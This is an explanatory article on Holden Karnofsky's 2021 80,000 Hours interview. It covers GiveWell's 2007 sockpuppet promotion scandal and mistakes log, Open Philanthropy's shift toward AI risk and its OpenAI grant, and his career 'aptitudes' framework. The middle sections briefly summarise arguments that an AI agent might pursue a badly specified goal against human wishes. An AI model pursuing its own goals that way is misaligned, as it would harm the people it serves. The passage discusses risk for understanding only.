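# Holden Karnofsky's 2021 interview on careers, and the mistakes of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

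## What is this interview, and what had GiveWell got wrong before it?

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and publishes recommendations for donors, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of it. On 26 August 2021 he was the guest on episode 110 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. All three organisations are part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had just reorganised into two divisions so that he could concentrate on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future of humanity is a leading moral priority.

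The episode, "Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass", is the second half of a conversation with Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours. The first half covered Karnofsky's "most important century" hypothesis, that this century could determine the very long-run future, mainly through AI. The second half runs for more than two and a half hours, and its transcript opens with about fifty minutes on careers. Karnofsky argues that people starting out should ask what they can become very good at before asking which job or problem to aim for. He and Wiblin then discuss the state of longtermism and its shortage of projects that can absorb large sums. They also discuss "cause X" (a hugely important moral problem that nobody has identified yet), Open Philanthropy's grants and the COVID pandemic. The last hour covers whether life has improved over human history, neglected historical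 figures, how to form beliefs, Karnofsky's own recent errors and having a child.

Two conflicts of interest come up in the interview. Wiblin tells listeners at the start that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helps lead, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and he later asks Karnofsky what 80,000 Hours is doing wrong. Karnofsky also mentions the AI company Anthropic as a place where listeners might do safety work, and discloses that his wife, Daniela, is its president. He had earlier twice used her move from the tech industry into AI as a model for his career advice, without naming her employer.

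The interview does not review GiveWell's early errors. Karnofsky mentions only in passing that he struggled with when to hire at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, because people who arrive too early want to help and nobody can yet tell them how. He is fairly relaxed about organisational mistakes in general, telling Wiblin that many of the most successful companies did embarrassing things early on, and that what mattered was doing one thing really well. He makes an exception for damaging mistakes that an organisation has to reckon with and apologise for.

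GiveWell made one of those in its first year. It keeps a public log of its mistakes, and an archived version with entries up to December 2014 covers the early years best.

### The deceptive promotion of December 2007

In December 2007, GiveWell's founders, the former hedge fund analysts Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, were getting a lot of publicity. According to Alliance, a philanthropy magazine, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both featured GiveWell on 20 December, and the founders appeared on CNBC the same day. That month they also promoted GiveWell online while hiding their connection to it. GiveWell later published what it describes as a complete list of these incidents.

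The most elaborate case was on Ask MetaFilter, a site where members answer one another's questions. Karnofsky, then executive director, posted as "geremiah" to ask for help deciding where to donate. He answered his own question as "Holden0", with a link to GiveWell, then returned as "geremiah" to praise GiveWell and mark that answer as the best. On Lifehacker, he again used "geremiah" to ask for a good charity and then to link to GiveWell. He also sent ten emails to bloggers suggesting that they write about GiveWell. He wrote them as if he had no connection to it and signed them with the name of a GiveWell staff member, Teel Lidow. A comment on the Wall Street Journal's site was posted as "Research24". Hassenfeld posted a link to GiveWell on MNSpeak.com as "Talia".

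The founders also left fourteen comments, seven each, under their real names but without clearly disclosing that they worked for GiveWell. Karnofsky's were on Boing Boing, The Huffington Post, The Consumerist and Luxist. Hassenfeld's were on the Wall Street Journal's site, Marginal Revolution, Buzz Builder and Boing Boing. Hassenfeld also wrote to one blogger from a personal address that didn't show that he worked for GiveWell.

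After MetaFilter members caught Karnofsky, they found more of his anonymous praise of GiveWell, along with comments in which he disparaged other nonprofits. By 31 December he had apologised on GiveWell's blog. In *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing*, Karnofsky (2007) admitted to "astroturfing", the practice of faking grassroots support. He explained that he had wanted people to judge GiveWell on its merits and not dismiss his comments as plugs.

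Karnofsky's apology was quick but incomplete. He wrote that he had sent the ten emails "from a handle that did not identify me", without saying that the name belonged to a colleague. In the comments he added that he and Hassenfeld had posted elsewhere under their own names, which was not true of "Talia". He also said he had never meant to hide that the GiveWell link on MetaFilter came from him. One of the site's moderators replied that she found this hard to believe. Another pointed out that nobody logs in under several accounts in a single thread by accident, and Karnofsky conceded that he had asked the question knowing he would answer it.

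The board of directors acted within days, as GiveWell (2008) announced on the same blog. Effective 3 January 2008, it removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, made him a program officer, fined him, and put him in a professional development and mentoring programme. The board did not penalise Hassenfeld at first, but after commenters asked why, it amended its statement on 11 January to fine him as well. It offered to return gifts to everyone who had donated since 1 December and promised a policy requiring staff and directors to disclose their affiliation whenever they communicated with others.

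Press reports described Karnofsky's fine as undisclosed, but GiveWell states in a Q&A about the affair that each man paid $5,000 out of his salary. Half of the $10,000 went to grants and half to Karnofsky's own professional development.

Many commenters thought the board's response far too mild and wanted both founders gone. One asked why the two men still worked there if the board condemned the deception in the strongest possible terms. Another could not see why poor judgement should disqualify an executive director but not a program officer. A third argued that a nonprofit has to be bigger than its founder, and that a board which thinks it cannot go on without him should close the organisation. A subtler objection was that if a board responds to a serious breach by affirming the offender's value, the next person who spots one will learn that complaining quietly to the leadership achieves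 little.

The board kept Karnofsky partly because GiveWell had promised grants to applicants and research to donors, and he was the person who could help deliver them. The board also argued that his earlier work showed real commitment, and that a startup trying something as new as transparent online grantmaking was bound to make mistakes. In a separate statement, the chairman and the treasurer vouched for his honesty and rejected the charge that he was running a scam for money. Both already knew him professionally and personally, which informed their testimony but made it hardly independent. Some commenters agreed with them, and one called the demotion excessive.

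The critics were right that the board had judged an incomplete record. A reader of GiveWell's blog found the "Research24" comment only after the board had met. Karnofsky did not remember writing it but recognised the account and the language as his own. One sceptic predicted that the founders would be back in their old positions within a year. By 2013, if not earlier, GiveWell was describing Karnofsky as co-executive director. However, no other deception of this kind appears in later versions of the log.

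### Errors of method, 2007 to 2010

The other early mistakes were honest ones, and they say more about how hard it is to compare charities.

For its first grants, in June 2007, GiveWell sorted charities into narrow "causes", or problem areas, such as saving lives in Africa and global poverty. It meant to rank all the applicants within a cause by one rough measure, which for saving lives was the cost per life saved. But as GiveWell explains in the archived log, charities within a cause did such different things that this worked much less well than it had hoped. GiveWell had also committed itself to one grant per cause, which made the problem worse. The board had high confidence in two of the life-saving applicants and very low confidence in every poverty applicant, yet GiveWell had to give equal sums to the top applicant in each cause and nothing to the life-saving runner-up. It responded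 by defining causes much more broadly, so that its next big report covered international aid as a whole and it could put money where its confidence was highest.

Its way of gathering information was also flawed. From June 2007 to May 2008 GiveWell relied overwhelmingly on open-ended grant applications and made little use of academic and other independent research. Charities found the paperwork a heavy burden for such small grants. The applications also lacked much of what GiveWell needed to decide, so its staff had to find it themselves. An outside critic, a nonprofit employee, had warned that detailed evaluation could easily use up 10 to 25% of grants as small as GiveWell's. A reader reposted the critic's long analysis in the comments under Karnofsky's apology.

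GiveWell then reversed the order of its work. It first did independent research to find promising approaches, then turned to promising charities that were willing to share information, and only then asked them specific questions. It also started talking to charities' staff earlier, because it had decided that it undervalued those conversations in the first year.

GiveWell's mistakes in 2008 came from trying to grow too soon. In January it hired its strongest volunteer to get more research done, and by the end of May he had left. Both sides agreed that GiveWell could not yet give someone with his skills the training and management he needed to be useful. It paused recruiting to design a proper process, but then made a series of hires in early 2009 without one, and those also ended quickly. Only two people hired in mid-2009 lasted substantially longer. The same difficulty, which Karnofsky mentions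 in passing in the interview, seems to have affected both rounds of hiring.

The same thing happened with marketing. After its first year, GiveWell decided to devote its second to increasing "money moved", the donations that its research influenced. Several months in, staff concluded that the effort was achieving too little and leaving too few resources for research, the core of the mission. They wrote a new business plan centred on research. In December 2008 they also discovered that the website had not been recording visits since May, so they had lacked this basic measure for the whole marketing push.

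The last of these errors came from listening to supporters, who told GiveWell that people wanted a clear bottom line they could act on quickly. So from July 2009 it gave every charity it examined between zero and three stars. The ratings did not distinguish between "we think this charity does poor work" and "we lack the information to be confident", and GiveWell had to add a note to its reviews explaining what zero stars meant. Similarly, a blog post on celebrated charities that GiveWell did not recommend sounded like a verdict against them, when it meant that the evidence was missing. In November 2010 GiveWell replaced the stars with wordier, more ambiguous conclusions that linked to the full reviews. Like the narrow causes, the stars had forced very different charities onto a single simple scale.

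### What GiveWell has added to the log, and what it has dropped

GiveWell has replaced that archived version several times. The current log (GiveWell, 2025), last updated in November 2025, has six major entries that the archived one lacks. The longest-running problem among them is that since 2016 much of GiveWell's research on health programs has stayed in internal documents because nobody took the time to make it publishable. GiveWell has improved on this, but in November 2025 it still had 22 grant pages unpublished more than three months after the grants were approved, eight of them after more than six months. In other new entries, GiveWell says that it used donors' email addresses in 2020 to build a Facebook marketing audience without first offering an opt-out, neglected staff diversity in hiring until 2014, and was slow to hire an economist. A smaller entry covers its forecast in late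 2021 that it would raise $1 billion a year by 2025. GiveWell now calls this a massive overestimate, and says that the way it talked about the expected surplus left donors believing it had more money than it could spend.

The most important additions for a donor are probably three entries that came out of "red teaming", in which GiveWell looked for flaws in its own top recommendations. None of them is in the April 2024 version (GiveWell, 2024). In one, GiveWell admits that it had not properly allowed for people who would get help elsewhere anyway. It had assumed that 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would obtain a bed net without a mass distribution campaign, a figure from trials about 30 years old. Newer evidence suggested 25 to 50% for children under three.

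For its rough correction, GiveWell assumes that 15% of people over three would also get a net anyway, and that each age group accounts for half of the benefit. The existing model is already based on 95% of people having no other source. At the lower figure for small children, the benefit therefore falls by 20/95 for that group and 10/95 for everyone else, an average of about 16%. At the higher figure, the reduction for small children rises to 45/95 and the average to about 29%. Unlike any of the 2008 entries, an error of that size directly affects how much good a donation does.

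GiveWell has also removed entries from the log. Those on open-ended applications, the marketing plan and premature hiring were gone by the March 2019 version (GiveWell, 2019). In the current log, GiveWell explains that it leaves out missteps that mainly harmed its own productivity or growth, but this rule doesn't appear at the top of the 2019 version or the April 2024 one. The rule fits the hiring and marketing entries well enough, but not really the applications entry, because much of the harm there was to charities. GiveWell has kept a very similar 2012 entry about taking too much of job applicants' time.

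An organisation that chooses its own entries can therefore make its past look tidier without writing anything false. But GiveWell leaves the old versions online, so readers can compare them, and not all the changes make it look better. In the archived log, GiveWell noted that the founders "did use our real first names" in many of the December 2007 comments, which reads like a small excuse. By 2019 it had rewritten the passage to stress that they had given neither their full names nor their connection to GiveWell.

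GiveWell also sometimes revisits old promises. In 2009 it misread a document from a charity it gave $125,000, and promised to have a second employee check key figures before publication. In 2016 it added that it did not always do this. Such admissions are good evidence because GiveWell had nothing obvious to gain from them.

A log can't include errors that the organisation hasn't noticed, and GiveWell learned of several of its own only because outsiders pointed them out. The charity Deworm the World reported a spreadsheet mistake that had added $100,000 to its own recommended grant in 2018. Malaria specialists told GiveWell that its assumptions about how long bed nets last might be too optimistic. GiveWell (2025) says on a separate page that it actively seeks outside assessments of its research, and for a donor those are probably a better test of its recommendations than its own list of mistakes.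 Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, keeps a similar log called *our mistakes*. It warns that the log is not exhaustive and advises readers to look directly at its work as well.

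## How did Open Philanthropy turn towards AI, and what did Karnofsky say it got wrong?

Karnofsky first heard the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous in 2007, the year he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, and he took about eight years to accept it. He heard it from supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the ideas of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published his thoughts on its blog. By then he believed that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and he thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

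### From critic to funder, 2012 to 2016

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute feared that somebody would build a machine vastly more intelligent than people, which would reshape the world to suit its own goal. It wanted to work out in advance how to make that goal "Friendly", meaning compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at over 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design of such a machine, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

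He also doubted that an advanced AI needed goals. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. He argued that an AI that worked as a "tool" like this would be far safer than an "agent" that acted on its own conclusions, and complained that the institute ignored the possibility. Yet he called reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) a fairly promising area for philanthropy. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, the post became the most-upvoted article ever on the forum Less Wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

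Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had reversed his position. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. In 2012 he had assumed that such an important topic must have experts, and that they stayed silent because they knew of strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, but were uninterested in them or feared looking unserious.

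In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because it made much the same case as the institute. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use the argument he had made about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

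Technical progress had also weakened the tool argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made a system's reasoning hard to inspect. AI companies now compete to sell agents, which supports this part of his correction. He also admitted to social influences, as he had grown closer to the EA community and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with strong connections to it. He considered his changing social circle a minor factor, though such influences are hard to judge in oneself.

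Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. The case rested on "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He worried about deliberate misuse and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal, and few people were working on either problem.

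Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been whether anybody could do useful work so early. Conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that they could, but he still saw few grants that were ready to make. Open Philanthropy therefore committed mainly senior staff time that year, largely to get more people with technical skills thinking about the risks. It also tested its case on AI researchers. It asked for 35 conversations, had 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But most of those it talked to had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the case look stronger than it was. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

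### The OpenAI grant and the split of 2021

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in reply. It reasoned that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the money.

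Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI's real benefit from the deal was an endorsement.

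The forecast behind the grant was right, since OpenAI is still one of the leading AI companies. The nonprofit has become a foundation valued at roughly $130 billion, much of it from its 26% stake in the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. It is much less clear whether the board seat made OpenAI any safer. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to establish what difference any director makes.

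Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who joined it that year, was one of the four directors who voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days. Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky whether he had regrets in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He said Open Philanthropy had wanted the board seat to help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good.

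By 2021 Karnofsky was spending more and more time on the long-run future, while his colleague Alexander Berger ran most of the work on helping people and animals alive today. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky presented Berger's promotion as recognition of this existing division of labour. Berger's side took the name Global Health and Wellbeing. This time, Karnofsky had changed focus mostly because of his own organisation's research. Open Philanthropy had spent years on reports about the future of AI, and he had just summarised them in the argument he defends in the first half of the conversation, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*.

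In July 2023, Karnofsky (2023) announced that Berger would become sole chief executive and that he himself would work only on AI. He left in April 2024. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note above Berger's *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*.

### More money than projects

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky compared longtermism to a young organisation that does not yet know what it is trying to do. He said longtermists had no long list of changes they were confident today's world needed, which made it hard to spend money well. Wiblin had expected the surplus of money to be temporary, because funding would attract people and projects, but he thought it had grown over the previous five years. Karnofsky agreed, and said longtermism was short of people who could run great projects and people who could identify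 them.

As a result, earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income) looked "a lot worse than it used to". Karnofsky still saw some value in it, because more donors would make organisations less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which sometimes supplied 95% of an organisation's budget. He thought this was unhealthy for both sides, because the grantee had nobody else to answer to and was afraid to displease Open Philanthropy.

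Karnofsky didn't doubt that Open Philanthropy could find "money pits", his term for causes that can absorb vast sums, such as climate change, disease surveillance and perhaps AI research that needs a lot of computing power. But he wanted to answer basic questions first, such as how large the risk from misaligned AI is. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy would fund research and the growth of the field, which would create more giving opportunities later. He said it would be fine to "shovel it all out in 20 years instead of right now", though he thought waiting a century was very unlikely to be a good idea.

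Wiblin objected that the most important moments in history might come before the money was spent. Karnofsky conceded that this would be very regrettable, but said one has to compare expected values. Open Philanthropy could put everything into biosecurity now, or it could save the money for AI, with some chance of having it at a crucial time and some chance of never finding a use for it. His "very rough feeling" was that saving the money was better.

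He gave no numbers. If there is an even chance of never finding a use for the money, saving is better only if each dollar saved, with its investment returns, does more than twice as much good in the other half of cases as a dollar spent today. That is quite possible if AI matters as much as he believes. The weakness is the timing. In 2016 he had argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036, was urgent for a philanthropist because new fields take so long to grow, yet he was now willing to wait until 2041.

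AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so Karnofsky's tolerance for a 20-year delay in spending now looks too risky. In practice, Open Philanthropy kept spending. In February 2025, for example, it invited proposals for technical work on AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million on them within five months. By that year Karnofsky thought that AI safety offered many well-defined projects, so his advice to build the field first looks good, and it probably helped to create those projects. The surplus was also less secure than it seemed in 2021, because much of the expected longtermist money vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

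### Why he preferred AI to an unknown cause or a wiser society

If longtermists had spare money and few projects, they could have spent some of it looking for a better cause, but Karnofsky thought effective altruists slightly overrated this search for "cause X". He pictured someone drawing causes from an urn. If the first three each offer a chance to benefit 10% of the world's population, it may be worth drawing again. But if the next one concerns what kind of civilisation will spread across the galaxy, another draw is unlikely to beat it. He would rather have creative people search for overlooked considerations within the AI problem, where he saw plenty of room for strange new ideas.

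The urn analogy works well for importance but less well for tractability, and Karnofsky admitted that tractability was a problem for AI. A smaller cause could still be the better one if people knew what to do about it. His own history also weakens his argument, because AI risk was once an odd idea that almost nobody took seriously, and he took eight years to see its merits. He accepted that the right amount to spend on the search was more than zero.

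He also had little enthusiasm for "broad longtermism", the attempt to improve the future by making the world generally richer, wiser or better governed. Berger had criticised it in another episode, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, where he called "societal judgment" vague and hard to quantify and was far more excited about making people healthier and wealthier. Karnofsky largely agreed. History offers only about three eras to learn from (foraging, farming and industry), and there is very little data from before the last few hundred years. Nobody can say with much confidence which general improvements made things go better, let alone which will matter over billions of years.

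Karnofsky ranked working backwards from the most important century first, and helping people in recognisable ways second. He put broad longtermism third because it gave up the common-sense benefits of global health work without aiming at the event he thought mattered most. Wiblin replied that hardly anyone had spent years on the question, so the lack of good measures proved little.

The ranking is also less strict than it sounds. Karnofsky was keen on fairly broad aims, such as international cooperation and getting thoughtful people into technology policy. When he discussed COVID later in the interview, he suspected that "effort beat foresight" and that the people who saw the pandemic coming were not necessarily the ones who helped most. He wondered whether having fewer "buffoons" in government might help more with AI than any special insight into it.

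### The AI deployment problem

When a listener asked what organisation he would found if he were starting again, Karnofsky chose one to study what he and his collaborator Luke Muehlhauser called the "AI deployment problem". Muehlhauser had previously directed the institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012.

The alignment problem is the technical problem of designing an AI that keeps helping people even when it is more capable than they are. The deployment problem is what a company or government should do when it is about to have a very powerful AI and does not know how safe it is. If it waits, somebody less careful may release a similar system first, but if it goes ahead, it may release something dangerous that more work could have made safer. It also has to decide whom to tell, how to approach the government, and what it wants the government to do with the system.

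Karnofsky thought the only way to study this was to work through many detailed scenarios and ask how a company or government should act in each. The scenarios would range from ones where the AI was definitely aligned to ones where it probably wasn't. He thought people were put off because each scenario would be too specific to come true, which makes writing it down feel crazy. He hoped that someone who kept at it would eventually turn the problem into narrower questions that new staff could learn to answer. He already wanted institutions to do this kind of analysis in 2016, but he told Wiblin five years later that he and Muehlhauser had still not managed to get people to work on it.

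### Two grants he was proud of

When asked which grants had gone especially well, Karnofsky first named the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises American policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $50 million. He praised its research on semiconductor export controls and said it had helped debunk some paranoid views of China in the national security community. Several of its people had gone into government, including its founder, Jason Matheny. Karnofsky was confident that CSET would stay strong under its new director, Dewey Murdick.

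CSET has indeed continued without its founder, who went on to run the RAND Corporation, a much larger research organisation. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China, the kind of policy that CSET had studied. It is hard to establish how much CSET contributed to these controls, or whether they make AI safer.

His other example was a grant of about $1 million to 1Day Sooner, which speaks for people willing to join human challenge trials, where researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. The hope was to test COVID vaccines faster. The colleague who handled COVID grants was overwhelmed and Berger was about to go on parental leave, so Karnofsky investigated the grant himself. He credited the group with a major role in getting challenge trials approved, but the trials came too late to help with the first vaccines. Infection rates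 had risen and the vaccines worked very well, so ordinary trials finished quickly.

British researchers ran a COVID challenge trial with 36 young volunteers in 2021, but to study the infection rather than test a vaccine. 1Day Sooner has since campaigned for challenge trials of other diseases, such as hepatitis C. Karnofsky said he would be glad to have made the grant even if it didn't succeed, because it might have shortened the pandemic by a month or more if events had gone slightly differently. That is a fair way to judge a gamble, but it makes the grant weak evidence of good judgement.

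### The mistakes he named

When Wiblin asked Karnofsky what he had got wrong over the previous couple of years, Karnofsky first said that Open Philanthropy had hired too aggressively while its longtermist side was still improvising, so managers could not guide new staff well. He said an organisation should build "a really good prototype widget or two" before it builds a widget factory. GiveWell had already recorded much the same mistake in 2008.

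But an organisation that hires slowly will train few people who can evaluate longtermist projects, and Karnofsky had just described a severe shortage of such people. Elsewhere in the interview he compares some organisations to a "giant clown car" that sheds junk as it races down the track, and says that moving faster often matters more. Both views can be right, but he doesn't say how to tell when the prototype is good enough.

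He also regretted not acting sooner and more boldly on the "most important century" hypothesis. He thought he had divided his time between too many things when he should have committed fully to a conviction that others did not share. He explained that he dislikes taking high-stakes action before researching it thoroughly, and thinks it unhealthy for a community to act on claims that nobody has written down properly. People who moved faster had predicted that he would never get there, and he was pleased to have proved them wrong.

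In 2016 Karnofsky had hoped to recognise the next promising cause faster, and in 2021 he again wished he had moved faster on AI. But he found it hard to wish that he had embraced every idea the first time it sounded right. A funder that did so would back a lot of bad ideas.

Karnofsky wished he had held back on hiring and committed himself sooner. These regrets are in tension, but they are compatible if boldness means clearing his own diary to concentrate on one problem, with a small team, until the work is well defined. He was planning roughly this in 2021. He was considering a year in which he would spend more than half his time thinking about AI alignment or deployment, and the longtermist team was not making hiring a priority. But a small team also limits how fast an organisation can move, and he does not say how he would make that trade-off.

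Finally, he had changed his mind about specialist grantmakers. In an earlier post he had argued that a funder does better with an expert devoted to one cause than with a generalist covering several. He now thought that generalists might often be better, because they can turn down anything that isn't amazing, whereas a specialist argues for a bigger budget and then spends it. The best grants also produce much of the impact, and many of them are obvious even to an outsider. Karnofsky had expected well-connected specialists to hear the truth from their friends in the field. He had since decided that this was hopeless, and that junior staff did better at it, because people are careful around anyone who controls a lot of money.

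CSET fits Karnofsky's claim that the best grants are obvious, since he says nobody at Open Philanthropy was undecided about it, and he made the 1Day Sooner grant himself as a generalist. But he picked both examples for their success and gives no comparison of results, so they prove little. He also says earlier in the interview that programme officers with good connections in a field are worth having because grantees will talk to them frankly, which is hard to reconcile with calling honest conversation hopeless. Some of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants came from getting to know researchers who would never have thought to apply. Karnofsky accepted that generalists know less and will miss things, and he wanted a mix of generalists and specialists.

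## What is an aptitude, and how does a person choose and test one?

In 2021 longtermism had plenty of money but few jobs in direct work, meaning work directly on the problem one cares about most. Many young people had accepted the argument about the most important century but had no obvious way to act on it. Karnofsky (2021), in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, offered them a way to start anyway. He published the post on 4 June, less than three months before he and Wiblin discussed the same ideas in the interview.

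### Aptitudes, causes and career paths

An aptitude is a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and carry from one cause to another. For example, someone who learns to manage people at a tech company still has that aptitude after moving to an AI lab.

Karnofsky contrasts this with two more common ways of planning. A person can start from a cause, for example by deciding that AI matters most and looking for any job in AI. Or they can start from a career path and aim for a particular kind of role, often in a particular cause or organisation. He thinks both are useful but hard to act on. Someone who wants to work at an EA organisation and gets no offer has little idea what to do next, and someone who gets a job in AI may learn little about which kind of job suits them. He also thinks most people are wrong about where they will be in ten years.

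He imagines two project managers. One hopes to learn skills that will get him a project management job at an EA organisation. The other has no plan and focuses on finding out whether she is good at project management. Twenty years later, EA organisations turn out not to need project managers, but an AI lab outside EA has an unforeseen job that requires a good manager. The planner could presumably do that job too, if he learned the same skills. But the second manager had been testing whether she was good at the work, which she could find out, and would have left project management early if she had been bad at it.

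Karnofsky concedes that the distinction between aptitudes and career paths is fuzzy. Information security and academia are career paths as much as aptitudes, because their steps are well defined and people have to start fairly early. He says that for someone who wants to be an economics professor, his framework adds nothing to the advice "go get an economics PhD".

Karnofsky told Wiblin that an aptitude is one kind of career capital. *80 000 hours new series on building skills* divides career capital into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character and savings. An aptitude belongs to the first group, though people who are good at something tend to gain connections and savings too.

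### The nine aptitudes

Karnofsky chose aptitudes that seemed to have a relatively high chance of contributing directly to longtermist goals, and says he has surely missed some.

| Aptitude | What it consists of | First job or trial | Sign of being on track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running and building organisations | Management, operations, recruiting, fundraising, finance, law | Any suitable job, ideally at a small organisation that is growing | Raises and promotions; impressive colleagues who would give a glowing reference |
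| Politics and bureaucracy | Rising to an influential role in a government or similar institution | Almost any job at an institution whose rules one could happily live by for years | Fast advancement by the institution's own standards; a sustainable life there |
| Research on core longtermist questions | Reaching correct conclusions on, say, which causes matter most or when transformative AI will come | Studying one question in depth and publishing one's view | Steady output, several new and valid points, agreement from people one respects, useful contacts |
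| Communication | Explaining existing ideas to a particular audience | A job in journalism or public relations; a blog or podcast | Success by the standards of the trade, or a growing following |
| Entrepreneurship | Founding an organisation and building it to last without its founder | Starting something one badly wants to exist, even an ordinary company | After two years, sound finances, no clear disasters and talented staff |
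| Community building | Bringing people with shared goals together | Making introductions and running meetups in one's free time | Ten or more regulars, a handful of them highly promising |
| Software engineering | Writing software for AI labs or for organisations that do heavy analysis | A coding course, then almost any engineering job with talented peers | As for running organisations |
| Information security | Protecting information from theft or tampering | A security job at any company, ideally a big tech firm | As for running organisations |
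| Academia | A doctorate, publications and eventually a professorship | Graduate study in a relevant field such as AI, biology or economics | As for politics |

Karnofsky thinks two to three years in communication should be enough to get a pretty good idea of how one is doing, and that in community building the signs should appear within one to three. For research, he guesses that somebody who is an excellent fit would mostly reach the milestones in a year of full-time independent work, or in two to three years at a fifth of their time. The part-time version is only five to seven months of work, but he thinks it can be enough because ideas develop in the background between sessions. He counts from when a person sets time aside and intends to use it, whether or not they then manage to work, because keeping going is one of the hardest parts.

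Entrepreneurship takes the longest to finish. Founders have to do many things "just well enough", with little guidance, and may need several years, sometimes more than ten, before they can responsibly leave. Karnofsky therefore recommends it only to people with a strong vision for a particular organisation. He also advises people early in their careers to start with one aptitude rather than two, and to add another when it clearly helps, as when an engineer learns to manage other engineers.

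Many of the signs in the table are conventional, which led to a misunderstanding. A reader commented that more than 60% of the longtermists they knew with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them. Karnofsky replied that he had never meant people to collect credentials. He is sceptical of advanced degrees unless somebody is confident they want a career that requires one. For politics, he suggests trying a junior job before graduate school. He values raises, promotions and good working relationships as early evidence of fit.

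80,000 Hours later published its own list of eight skill sets, and says that discussions with Karnofsky and his post partly inspired its focus on skills. Five of the eight correspond closely to his aptitudes. The others are engineering, experience with an emerging power and expertise in a top problem, the last of which requires a person to choose a cause first. But *The most useful skills for making a difference* recommends choosing mainly by which skill a person could be best at, which is very close to Karnofsky's view.

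### Choosing an aptitude and testing it

A person starts by guessing which aptitude might suit them. People who call Karnofsky for advice often begin with the job they want in ten years, and he steers them to the jobs they are considering now. He asks what they have liked and done well, and what they would do all day in each job. He then usually recommends the job that matches what they have liked and done well, even if they have calculated that another would have more impact. He also suggests kinds of work that callers have ruled out only because no EA organisation offers them.

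His post gives two rules of thumb for choosing an aptitude. One is to "minimize N", where N is the number of people the job market rates above you at that aptitude. If someone thinks employers would prefer 5,000 other people as engineers but only 300 as managers, they should try management. Nobody knows their own N, so in practice this means "do what you'll succeed at". The rule only makes sense for useful aptitudes, because anyone can get N close to zero by choosing something obscure enough. Karnofsky says in the interview that plenty of aptitudes are much less likely than his nine to lead anywhere good. He warns especially against jobs that everybody wants, such as some kinds of entertainment, where newcomers are easy to replace and may spend five years fetching coffee in the hope of an audition. He counts being a novelist among these jobs, and had long wanted to be one himself.

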